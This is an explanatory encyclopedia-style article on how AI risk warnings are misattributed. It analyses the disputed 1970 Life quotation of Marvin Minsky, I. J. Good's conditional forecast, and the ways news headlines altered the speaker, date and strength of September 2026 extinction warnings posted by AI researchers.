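# Misattributed AI Risk Claims: How Experts Are Credited with Warnings and Dates They Did Not Give, and How Language Models Should Respond

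## What a correct attribution has to get right

Misattributed AI risk claims credit a named person with a warning, probability or date about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that the person never gave, or gave in a weaker, conditional or older form. They appear in news reports, social media posts and chatbot answers. Researchers disagree widely about the danger, and the probabilities of catastrophe attributed to well-known people range from almost zero to near certainty. Readers who cannot judge the technical arguments base much of their opinion on reports of who holds which view.

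An attribution is a statement that a particular person said, wrote or believes something. It is a misattribution if it gets the speaker, content, strength, conditions, time frame or date wrong. A correct attribution matches the original recording, transcript, post, paper or signed text, whether or not the claim itself is true.

### The parts of a risk claim

This example sentence and the researcher in it are invented: "In May 2024, at a conference in Oslo, Dr. Varga said that if companies build machines smarter than people without better safety methods, there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050." Each row below changes only one part of the sentence.

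| Part | Altered version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Dr. Varga's employer said it | One scientist's judgement becomes an institution's position |
| Outcome | AI causes a "catastrophe" | The claim now covers events that most people would survive |
| Strength | AI "will" cause extinction | A one-in-ten risk becomes a flat prediction |
| Condition | The report leaves out the "if" clause | A warning about one course of action becomes a forecast |
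| Time frame | By 2030 | The same risk falls within 6 years instead of 26 |
| Date and place | Dr. Varga "says" it, in an article of 2026 | Readers take an old statement for her present view |

A misattribution can understate an expert's warning as well as exaggerate it. If Dr. Varga puts the risk of extinction at one in ten, it is a misattribution to report that Dr. Varga "sees a remote possibility" of extinction.

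A missing condition is easy to overlook, but it can change the probability an expert is credited with. Let B stand for companies building such machines without better safety methods, and E for extinction by 2050. Then P(E) = P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | not B) × P(not B). Dr. Varga gave only P(E | B), which is 10%. Suppose she puts the chance of B at 40% and thinks the risk is negligible otherwise. Her overall probability of extinction is then 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%, and a headline figure of 10% is two and a half times too high. If she thinks B is almost certain, the headline is about right, but readers can't tell from her sentence how likely she thinks B is.

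Outcomes and time frames follow a simpler rule: a narrower claim cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Extinction by 2050 includes extinction by 2030, so the earlier date cannot be the more probable of the two. A reporter who keeps the 10% but gives an earlier date therefore makes the claim stronger. So does a reporter who keeps the number but replaces a broad category of disaster with the worst outcome in it.

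### Terms without a fixed meaning

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, with no agreed outcome, condition or time frame. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some possible meanings: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200, or the chance that we die soon after a certain kind of AI arrives, given that it arrives. Nathan Barnard, in *Taboo P(doom)*, points out that two people can give the same number while one means the death of everyone and the other means a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and people may live very well. A comment on his post distinguishes the chance that things will go badly from the chance that a bad end is already inevitable. Another forum comment, under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, distinguishes between AI takeover, extinction, and extinction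 that results from takeover. Someone who reads "Her P(doom) is 10%" therefore can't tell which outcome, condition or time frame she had in mind.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction but is a broader category. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently damage its prospects. The Alignment Forum's entry on *existential risk* gives the example of permanent global totalitarianism, which people could live under for a very long time. So a 10% probability of extinction implies at least a 10% probability of existential catastrophe, but the reverse does not hold. Specialists have not settled the boundary. Hilary Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and surveys several rival definitions.

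Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that performs at least as well as people at most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people in nearly everything. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of capability will arrive, so a report that keeps the year but replaces AGI with superintelligence changes the forecast. The report should also specify whether the year is the one the forecaster considers most likely or the one by which she sees a 50% chance of arrival. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and its authors may not think the story as a whole is likely.

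### Quotation, paraphrase, inference and belief report

A quotation gives a person's own words. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's verbatim, which lends authority to the statement. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a magazine profile whose quotations differed from the tapes of his interviews. The profile quoted him as saying that he had changed his name because "it sounded better", but on tape he said he "just liked it". The Court thought that difference immaterial. The profile also quoted him as saying that he didn't know why he had included a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis in a lecture. On tape he said he had included it because it was true and he believed it. The Court found this difference material because the profile made a remark he believed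 seem like one he had made without a reason.

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the Court held that deliberately changing someone's words counts as knowing falsehood in libel law only if the change materially alters their meaning. Justice White disagreed, arguing that a reporter who puts words in quotation marks, knowing that the person did not say them, has told a knowing falsehood whatever the words mean. The majority's test is for deciding when a speaker can win damages, so a reporter can pass it and still misquote someone. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, a later jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness required for libel. To be accurate, a quotation should meet White's standard and use the speaker's actual words, while a paraphrase need only meet the majority's and avoid materially changing the meaning.

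Philosophers call paraphrase indirect discourse, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *propositional attitude statements* describes as conveying the content of an utterance. A paraphrase can leave out the speaker's exact wording, hesitation and the name of the conference, but it must keep any condition the speaker attached to the claim.

Exact words can also mislead. LexPlug's brief on *Price v. Stossel* describes a broadcast that showed a preacher apparently boasting of his wealth. The words were his, but in the sermon he was speaking as a hypothetical character. The trial court compared the clip with the preacher's real wealth and found it substantially true. The appeal court said the trial court should have compared the clip with the sermon. A researcher who says "a pessimist would tell you we have five years" could be misrepresented in the same way.

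An inference is a conclusion the reporter draws. A reporter might conclude from the Oslo sentence that Dr. Varga wants a halt to AI development. She may want one, but she did not say so, so a careful reporter presents the conclusion as their own.

A belief report states what someone else believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the standard example, "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown", which can be true even if Jack did not break his crown. Changing "Dr. Varga said in 2024" to "Dr. Varga believes" assumes that she meant what she said and has not changed her mind. Speakers also report other people's beliefs, and careless listeners attribute those beliefs to the speaker. If Dr. Varga says that many colleagues expect AGI within five years, that timeline should be attributed to the colleagues. Similarly, the profile in the Masson case quoted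 him as saying that two senior analysts thought of him as an "intellectual gigolo", and the Court read this as a report of their opinion, not an admission by Masson.

### Faults that resemble misattribution

An attribution can be correct even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. If someone predicted AGI by 2025 and it did not arrive, a report of that prediction is still correct, and softening the report afterwards would make it incorrect.

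A speaker's annoyance at a paraphrase doesn't prove that it is inaccurate. People dislike seeing a long, qualified answer reduced to one line, and some regret what they said. The paraphrase is fair if it keeps the outcome the speaker described, how strongly they claimed it, the condition they attached and the time frame. A complaint is still a reason to check the recording, which may show that the speaker is right. A later clarification should be reported separately, with its own date.

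A true claim about AI is misattributed if it is credited to the wrong person. Fact-checkers who test only whether the claim is true will miss the error.

### Where a language model's answer comes from

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings and leaves no index from a statement to the page it came from. If a user asks what Dr. Varga predicted, a model answering from training alone produces words that are likely in that context, which may not be hers. With retrieval, a search tool finds documents when the user asks and adds their text to the model's input, so the answer can rest on a page the user can open. The page may still misquote her, and the model may misread it. Fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source is called hallucination. Some questions encourage it with a false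 premise, such as "Why did Dr. Varga predict extinction by 2030?" when she made no such prediction. A model can also decline to assert what it cannot support, which researchers call abstention.

### Why a false attribution matters even if the claim is true

The case against careless attribution rests on how people use experts.

1. Most people cannot judge the arguments about AI risk for themselves.
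2. They therefore defer to experts, and give a claim more or less weight according to who makes it.
3. An expert's name properly lends that weight only to what the expert actually claimed.
4. A false attribution puts the name on something else.

The claim then carries weight that nobody has earned for it, and this holds even if it happens to be true.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) supports the opening premise in *Experts*. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which belong to a field and which outsiders cannot check, from exoteric statements, which outsiders can check. Much of a technical argument is esoteric. An outsider may understand the sentence "this training method will not scale to stronger systems" but be unable to tell whether it is right. She can still learn something from who says it. Goldman imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether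 the hearer should accept it depends partly on whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor she knows or a nine-year-old child.

When experts disagree, Goldman offers outsiders five kinds of evidence: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Misattribution can distort several of these. An invented forecast that fails counts against the track record of someone who never made it. An invented warning repeated on forty websites looks like wide agreement, but as Goldman says of rumours, repetition adds no evidence when everyone relied on the same story. When the head of an AI company is quoted warning about the company's own products, the warning is easier to believe, even if it is fabricated, because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. The Supreme Court made the same point about quotations in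 which people condemn themselves.

A false attribution can keep a reader from knowing a claim even when the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. In both, Wilma has good reason to trust Fred, who tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first case Fred knows this. In the second he made it up, and by luck Barney was there. Wilma's belief is true both times, but it seems to be knowledge only when Fred knew. A reader who accepts a 10% risk because a reporter wrongly credits Dr. Varga with that figure is in the same position as Wilma in the second case, even if 10% is the right answer. Her belief depends on both the reporter's word that Dr. Varga gave the figure and Dr. Varga's word that it is correct. Scholars of hadith, the reports of the prophet Muhammad's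 sayings and doings, dealt with longer chains of this kind, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a report's authenticity depended on every link.

Philosophers disagree about how much an expert's word should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of testimony describes one view that an expert's word replaces the listener's other reasons on the question, and a rival view that it is one strong reason among others. A false attribution does more damage if the replacement view is right, because a listener who trusts the attribution then sets aside good reasons of her own in favour of a statement the expert never made.

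### The objection that only arguments count

Someone might object that crediting the wrong expert is only a clerical error when the listener has the whole argument, since a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. In symbols, P(H | A, X) = P(H | A), where H is the claim, A is the complete argument and X is the fact that an expert endorses the claim. An expert's endorsement is evidence that good arguments exist, and a listener who already has the arguments does not need that evidence.

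The equation holds for a listener who has all of A and can judge it. According to Goldman, an outsider usually lacks some or all of the premises, the skill to tell how far they support the conclusion, and knowledge of the counterarguments and the replies to them. Even a well-informed reader has the last of these gaps, because an expert is more likely to know of contrary evidence that nobody has mentioned. Goldman thinks an outsider can still learn from a debate she cannot fully follow. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But this is evidence about the speakers, so it misleads if the report attributes one expert's statements to the other.

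Risk claims usually reach the public as headlines that give a name and a percentage but no argument. Readers then have nothing to weigh except the name, so the objection that misattribution matters little is weakest for these headlines. The objection is stronger when a report sets out its reasoning in full, because a wrong name then distorts the reader's judgement much less.

A false attribution can harm the person named even when the claim itself is true. The Supreme Court used the example of John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a journalist had invented the quote, it could have injured Lennon's reputation whether or not the comparison was true. An invented prediction of catastrophe can likewise injure the reputation of a cautious researcher, as can an invented reassurance attributed to someone who has spent years giving warnings.

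## Quotations that are disputed or known only at second hand

A reader can check an attribution against the speaker's own words only if those words survive in print or on a recording. Some well-known early forecasts about AI are known only from a journalist's or colleague's account of what the speaker told them. In one famous case, the speaker denied having made the forecast.

### Minsky in *Life* magazine

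Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine ran a feature by the journalist Brad Darrach on Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. On the contents page, the publisher, Time Inc. (1970), promised readers the "fearsome reality" of a machine with a mind of its own.

Darrach wrote in *Shaky, the first electronic person* that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within "three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. In the same quotation, Minsky said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then teach itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later.

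Darrach wrote that he had put Minsky's forecast to other researchers, that many of them thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. He added that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as hoopla.

The remark about pets comes later in the article. Darrach attributes it to Minsky in the text, and a large-type heading repeats it without the context: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach had just reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem of control solved before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. Darrach then imagined a computer that ran the economy or the nuclear defences and rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation. The quotation attributed to Minsky follows, beginning "Once the computers got control". The pets line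 is therefore a warning about what could follow a particular failure, and a writer who presents it as a forecast misreports it even if Minsky said every word.

### Minsky's denial

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found reports of Minsky's denial in three books. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that Minsky produced "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". Daniel Crevier wrote in a 1993 history that Minsky vehemently denied the three-to-eight-year statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Minsky called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998).

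All three books depend on Minsky's word, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one. The timing of his objection matters more, because if Crevier is right, Minsky objected in 1970, before anyone could know that the forecast would fail, and so was not reacting to its failure. He may still have regretted a careless remark once his colleagues could read it.

The letter could settle part of the question, such as whether Minsky also denied the pets line. Muehlhauser had not found a copy by 2016 and listed its contents among the things he still wanted to know. McCorduck wrote of "quotations", plural, which could include the pets line, but Crevier's account and the Stork interview concern only the forecast.

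Bert Raphael, one of three men whom Darrach named as heads of the Shakey project, also criticised Darrach's reporting. McCorduck quotes him as saying that the article contained "many direct quotes that were imaginary or completely out of context". In the article's opening scene, Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a ramp up to a platform, climb the ramp and shove a block off. According to Raphael, the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's time there and never demonstrated anything for him. If so, Darrach made up something he claimed to have seen, and he might also have made up quotations. But Raphael had a laboratory's reputation to protect. He also worked in California, while Darrach placed his conversations with Minsky's group at MIT, so Raphael's account is evidence about Darrach's honesty but not direct evidence of what Minsky said.

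Muehlhauser also points out several errors by Darrach, who misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. The wrong names suggest carelessness, but they are much weaker evidence of invention than Raphael's testimony. The "15 years" that Darrach heard so often also looks unrepresentative. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50.

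There is also a case for believing Darrach. He wrote that he heard the forecast from Minsky directly, he quoted it at length, and it fits what Minsky said elsewhere. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In a panel discussion published around that time, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory.

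### What Minsky remembered

In the Stork interview, Minsky also described his 1970 view as realism and summed it up with a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that, with really hard work, an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years. That range is compatible with almost any forecast, including Darrach's.

The earliest version of the remark that Muehlhauser could find from McCarthy dates from 1977, when McCarthy said that future AI work needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article reported that he gave the same range for domestic robots. By 1981 both the numbers and the subject had changed, and Minsky was quoting McCarthy as having said "four to 400 years" about a truly intelligent machine. Minsky may have remembered his own earlier views correctly, but there is no known record from 1970 of the saying he used to describe them.

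Minsky may have made some such joke to Darrach, who turned it into a forecast. The phrasing is similar, with "in from four to four hundred years" in Minsky's recollection and "in from three to eight years" in *Life*. This is speculation, but Minsky could have said something about dates without saying what *Life* printed.

Minsky's other forecasts do not settle the matter either. In an interview on Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's website, he says machine intelligence will take 100 to 500 years to catch up with people and pass them, but he may have changed his mind between interviews or answered different interviewers differently.

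### How much a denial should count

A denial is evidence against a quotation to the extent that people deny false quotations more often than true ones. Let Q mean that the speaker said the words, and D that the speaker denies it. Then:

P(Q | D) = P(D | Q) × P(Q) / [P(D | Q) × P(Q) + P(D | not Q) × P(not Q)]

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the quotations in a magazine are genuine, and that the people quoted deny 80% of the false ones and 10% of the genuine ones. A denial then lowers the probability that a quotation is genuine from 90% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or about 53%.

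The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 70% of this reporter's quotations are genuine, the figure falls to about 23%, which is why Raphael's complaint matters even though he did not hear the conversation with Minsky. If the remark is so embarrassing that people who had said it would deny it 40% of the time, the figure for the original magazine rises to about 82%. Nobody knows the right numbers for Minsky and Darrach, and reasonable choices can put the result above or below 50%.

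A denial should be weighed alongside other evidence, since otherwise public figures could cast doubt on any awkward quotation by denying it. When a tape exists, as it did in the Masson case, a listener can check it instead of relying on either side's memory. Muehlhauser mentions no tape or notes of Darrach's conversation with Minsky, but there was a reported objection at the time, and a second person accused the same article of invention. A politician who waits ten years to deny a remark reported by a journalist with a good record has a much weaker claim.

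### How the quotation circulates

Most people who repeat the *Life* quotation leave out the dispute. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, includes it in a timeline of the field's exaggerations as something Minsky told the magazine. The educational site AIWS.net has an entry on it in its series *This week in The History of AI*. The entry's headline accurately says only that *Life* quoted Minsky, but the text says that Minsky "made this bold claim" and then adds the pets line as if he had said it next. The entry also drops the word "from" inside the quotation marks and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". It does explain that Minsky meant the pets line as a warning against letting computers control vital systems.

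A copy of the Wikiquote page on *Marvin Minsky* presents the pets line better. It includes the two sentences before the line, one of them about computers getting control, and gives the magazine's date and page so that readers can look it up.

The omission does more harm in a list that scores predictions. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, records the *Life* forecast as closed and incorrect, with 1978 as the predicted year of arrival. It also states that the prediction relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI, the rule-based approach of the time, although Minsky's quoted words give no such reason. Someone who uses the archive to judge how well AI pioneers forecast will count against Minsky a failed prediction he may not have made.

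Critics of Minsky's optimism don't need the *Life* quotation, because he made a bold forecast in his own book. In *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He added that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Even so, Boys Who Cried AI alters them. Its entry for 1967 cuts the middle of the sentence without marking the omission. This hardly changes the meaning, but the entry also lists the predicted year as 1997, based on the common assumption that a generation is thirty years. A generation of twenty years would give 1987. The archive states its assumption, so a careful reader can tell that Minsky did not name the year, but anyone who copies only the date will wrongly credit him with naming it.

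### I. J. Good and the chess champion

A forecast can be second-hand without being disputed. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Steve Coles, the editor of ACM SIGART's newsletter for AI researchers, wrote in *SIGART Newsletter Number 36* (1972) that Good expected such a machine no more than five years after a chess program became capable of defeating the world champion. Coles cited a *New Scientist* article by Donald Michie, who had founded the AI laboratory at Edinburgh. By the time it reached the newsletter, Good's definition had weakened slightly, to a machine "intellectually superior to man in all aspects of thought".

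Good's five years were to start only once the condition about chess was met. Coles printed a rating scale that put the best chess program at 1,500 points and the American champion Bobby Fischer at 2,824, so that was not about to happen. A reader who remembered "five years" but forgot the chess would think Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 1977. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the five years ended in 2002 at the latest.

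Good's own publications provide a check. Muehlhauser quotes Good's 1962 guess that machines would drive an explosive development in science in 1978. In 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he dated it "c. 1994 ± 10", or between 1984 and 2004. An unconditional forecast of 1977 would contradict the estimate he had published two years before, but the conditional version does not. This is a reason to think Michie and Coles reported him fairly.

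Good's choice of subject does not show how dangerous he thought it was. In 1959 he wrote that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. That passage and the one from 1962 describe enormous change, but neither predicts human extinction, so crediting him with that warning requires another source.

### When to call a quotation disputed

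"Disputed" is the right word for a quotation when three things are true:

- A named person reported hearing the words.
- Someone in a position to know, usually the speaker, has denied that the speaker said them.
- No recording, manuscript or other record settles the question.

A quotation is disputed only if someone denies that the words were said. A speaker who says "I was joking" or "I no longer think so" has accepted the quotation. If nobody has denied the words, the quotation is second-hand, and a writer should name the person who reported it. A writer should call a quotation fabricated only when there is positive evidence, such as a full recording that doesn't contain the words, or citations that lead back only to the output of an AI tool.

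| Statement | Earliest known source | Evidence against it | Fair wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | His own book, 1967 | None | "Minsky wrote" |
| Minsky: average human intelligence in three to eight years | Darrach, 1970 | Minsky's denial, and Raphael's complaint about the article | "*Life* quoted Minsky as saying, though he denied it" |
| Minsky: computers might keep people as pets | Darrach, 1970 | No specific denial known, but McCorduck reports that he denied quotations in the article | "*Life* quoted Minsky as saying, in an article he denounced" |
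| Good: ultraintelligence within five years of a program able to beat the chess champion | Michie, 1972, cited by Coles | None known | "Michie reported that Good believed" |

The *Life* forecast can be disputed even if one side is more likely to be right. One reader may find Raphael's account convincing and conclude that Darrach probably invented the quotation, while another may think it sounds just like Minsky. Both readers should still report the quotation along with the denial. Minsky's letter or Darrach's notes could change the verdict if someone found them.

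## Warnings that lose their qualifications when repeated

Nobody can now check what Minsky said to Darrach. In September 2026, AI researchers posted warnings of human extinction on the social network X, where any reporter could copy them. Nobody disputed the wording, yet several news outlets changed it, most often in the headline.

### The posts

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his best-known post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* includes in full, he wrote of "the people building AI" that they "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt and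 that senior people privately admitted fears that they toned down for the press. He ended, "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human goals. He replied within an hour and a half, judging by the timestamps on the posts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate of the probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track" to get one. According to a Sky News report carried by Gaydio, he also wrote on X that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about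 AI building smarter versions of itself.

Two other researchers who joined the discussion, Samuel Marks and Jason Wolfe, made different claims again.

| Speaker | Position | Whose view | Outcome | Strength | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | "The people building AI" | Death of everyone | "Could" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | Anthropic, current employee | His own | Death of everyone | More than 10% | Next decade, so until about September 2036 |
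| Marks | Anthropic, current employee | "AI developers" | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "Could" | "The next few years" |
| Wolfe | OpenAI, current employee | His own | "Literal extinction" | Did not know his probability | None |

Coxon's period is less than half as long as Hubinger's, whether "the end of the decade" means the end of 2029 or the end of 2030.

### How a warning turns into a deadline

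Coxon's sentence reports a belief, attributes it to other people, and describes what they believe as a possibility with a latest date. A careless reporter can lose these features one at a time:

1. People building AI believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
2. Coxon believes that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
3. Coxon believes that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade.
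4. Coxon predicts that AI will kill everyone in 2030.

Each version resembles the one before it, but different evidence would prove them wrong. A survey could show that few AI developers hold the belief Coxon described, whatever later happens to humanity. A prediction of extinction in 2030 is wrong if people are still alive in 2031. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives some informal evidence about what developers believe, saying that many employees of the leading laboratories share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

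Changing "people building AI believe" to "Coxon believes" is the mildest of these changes, because Coxon plainly shares the fear. He made the comparison with other human activities in his own voice, and *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reports that Coxon is afraid AI could kill us, so "Coxon warns that AI could kill everyone" is a fair paraphrase. But the date in his post is part of the belief he attributed to others, and he gave no probability.

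"Will" is a much bigger change than "believes", and none of the headlines compared here went that far. The closest, over Italiano (2026), *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, attributes to the labs the belief that AI "can" kill us all by 2030. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro worries about the next retelling. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), he asks editors to keep "could" in headlines because it separates a possible outcome from an inevitable one. He also points out that a date is an additional claim. Predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is not the same as predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will kill everyone by then.

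"By" and "within" give a latest date, so an event in 2027 would fit "by the end of the decade" as well as one in 2030. A reader who remembers only "2030" has mistaken the end of a period for the predicted date of the event.

### Reports that changed the speaker

Coxon's warning appears in several versions in a single commentary in the magazine Fortune (Forlini, 2026). The headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributes the belief to Coxon himself and changes "the end of the decade" to a year. The title stored for sharing the piece on social media, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, has no date. In the article, Forlini quotes Coxon's sentence correctly and later paraphrases him as claiming that AI could kill us "someday". A reader who saw only the shared link and another who saw only the headline would disagree about whether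 Coxon had named a year.

The headline of South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) quotes a resigning researcher but omits the people who hold the belief and replaces "it" with "AI". The full sentence appears in the synopsis below. Lack of space is a poor excuse for the cut, since Gizmodo's headline, *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’*, includes who holds the belief. Gizmodo's headline omits the date, which makes it less informative but not false. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the belief to the teams building AI.

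The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's figure with Coxon's date, though neither man gave that figure for that date. In the article, Chen attributes the 10% to Hubinger and gives his time frame correctly.

The combined claim is also stronger than Hubinger's. If he had meant exactly 10% over ten years, with the same risk each year, the risk over the roughly 4.3 years from September 2026 to the end of 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%. His figure for 2030 could be higher, because he said "more than" 10% and may think the danger is concentrated in the early years, but his post doesn't give enough information to work it out.

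Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) calls Hubinger a former Anthropic employee in its headline and text. Fortune (2026) correctly described him and Marks as current employees. The difference affects how readers weigh the warning, because an employee who says publicly that his employer has no plan for its central safety problem takes a risk that a former employee does not. The Briefly News headline also puts "Shut It Down" in quotation marks before "Former Anthropic Employee Warns", so readers will take the words for Hubinger's. The only similar words in the article come from a reader, who joked that someone would find a way to shut AI down if it took money from billionaires. The article also extends to other leading companies Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan, though his post did not mention those companies.

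Other writers credited the company with what its employee said. Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, is no doubt rhetorical, but anyone who sees only the title will think the company made a threat, when in fact an employee gave a warning. By contrast, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) states that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

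Small biographical errors matter too. NDTV wrote that Coxon left Anthropic "after a three-year stint", but in the post it then quoted, the three years cover both companies. According to Chen, Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026. Readers who think he spent three years there will give more weight to what he says about the company.

### Reports that changed the date

In its full headline, Zeteo said nine AI experts were warning that AI could kill us all "very soon". One of them, Wolfe, had written that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction". He called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a path between the bad outcomes, but he gave no date and was discussing a wider range of outcomes than the death of everyone. Anna Wang of Anthropic, also on the list, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan yet for the risks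 from self-improving AI, but she gave no date for extinction either. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote, also without giving a date, that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

To its credit, Zeteo embedded the posts, so readers can quickly see the mismatch. A headline about nine researchers who fear that AI could go disastrously wrong would have represented all of them accurately.

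News Radio 830 KHVH's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) also uses "soon" in its title in place of Hubinger's ten years, though the page's summary includes the ten years. The word isn't clearly wrong, since some people would call a decade soon for the end of humanity, but readers could take it to mean next year.

Axios opened its report by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". That fits Coxon's post and perhaps Marks's "next few years", but not Hubinger's ten-year time frame, most of which falls after 2030. The three posts appear directly below the opening sentence, with their different time frames intact.

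Repetition can also understate a warning. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, includes words in quotation marks that Coxon did not write. "Within a decade" means by 2036, but the people Coxon described feared for the years up to about 2030. The article itself quotes him accurately.

### Reports that changed the strength

Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound, so it excludes 5% but allows 15% or 60%. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presents the bound as a point estimate, and the opening sentence adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger did not attach to his number. If the risk is 10% only without proper safeguards, and proper safeguards are likely, his overall estimate would be well below 10%. Maxwell embeds the post, and she also reports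 that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, which many shorter accounts left out.

The low risk from present models is consistent with the 10%, which concerns what companies might build by 2036. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which reproduces part of a BBC report, gives both assessments. A reader who sees only the 10% may think Hubinger believes the current version of Claude might kill everyone.

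CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) keeps the lower bound but omits the ten-year timeframe. It also combines "chance" with "could". Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will, because something that could happen may still not happen. Hubinger's own two sentences make the two easy to combine, but he was almost certainly giving the probability of the deaths themselves. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, reads him as putting the chance that AI "kills all humans" above 10%.

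Two reports understated the warnings considerably. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase covers even a one-in-a-billion chance, and Hubinger had said more than one in ten. PBS reported Coxon as warning that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. Coxon had said they believed AI could kill everyone, while "threaten human life" could describe a danger to only a few people. "Some" is also weaker than his phrase "the people building AI", although Lambert's doubt that a majority hold this belief suggests that "some" may be more accurate. A reporter who thinks Coxon overgeneralised should say so separately, because correcting him in the paraphrase hides what he claimed.

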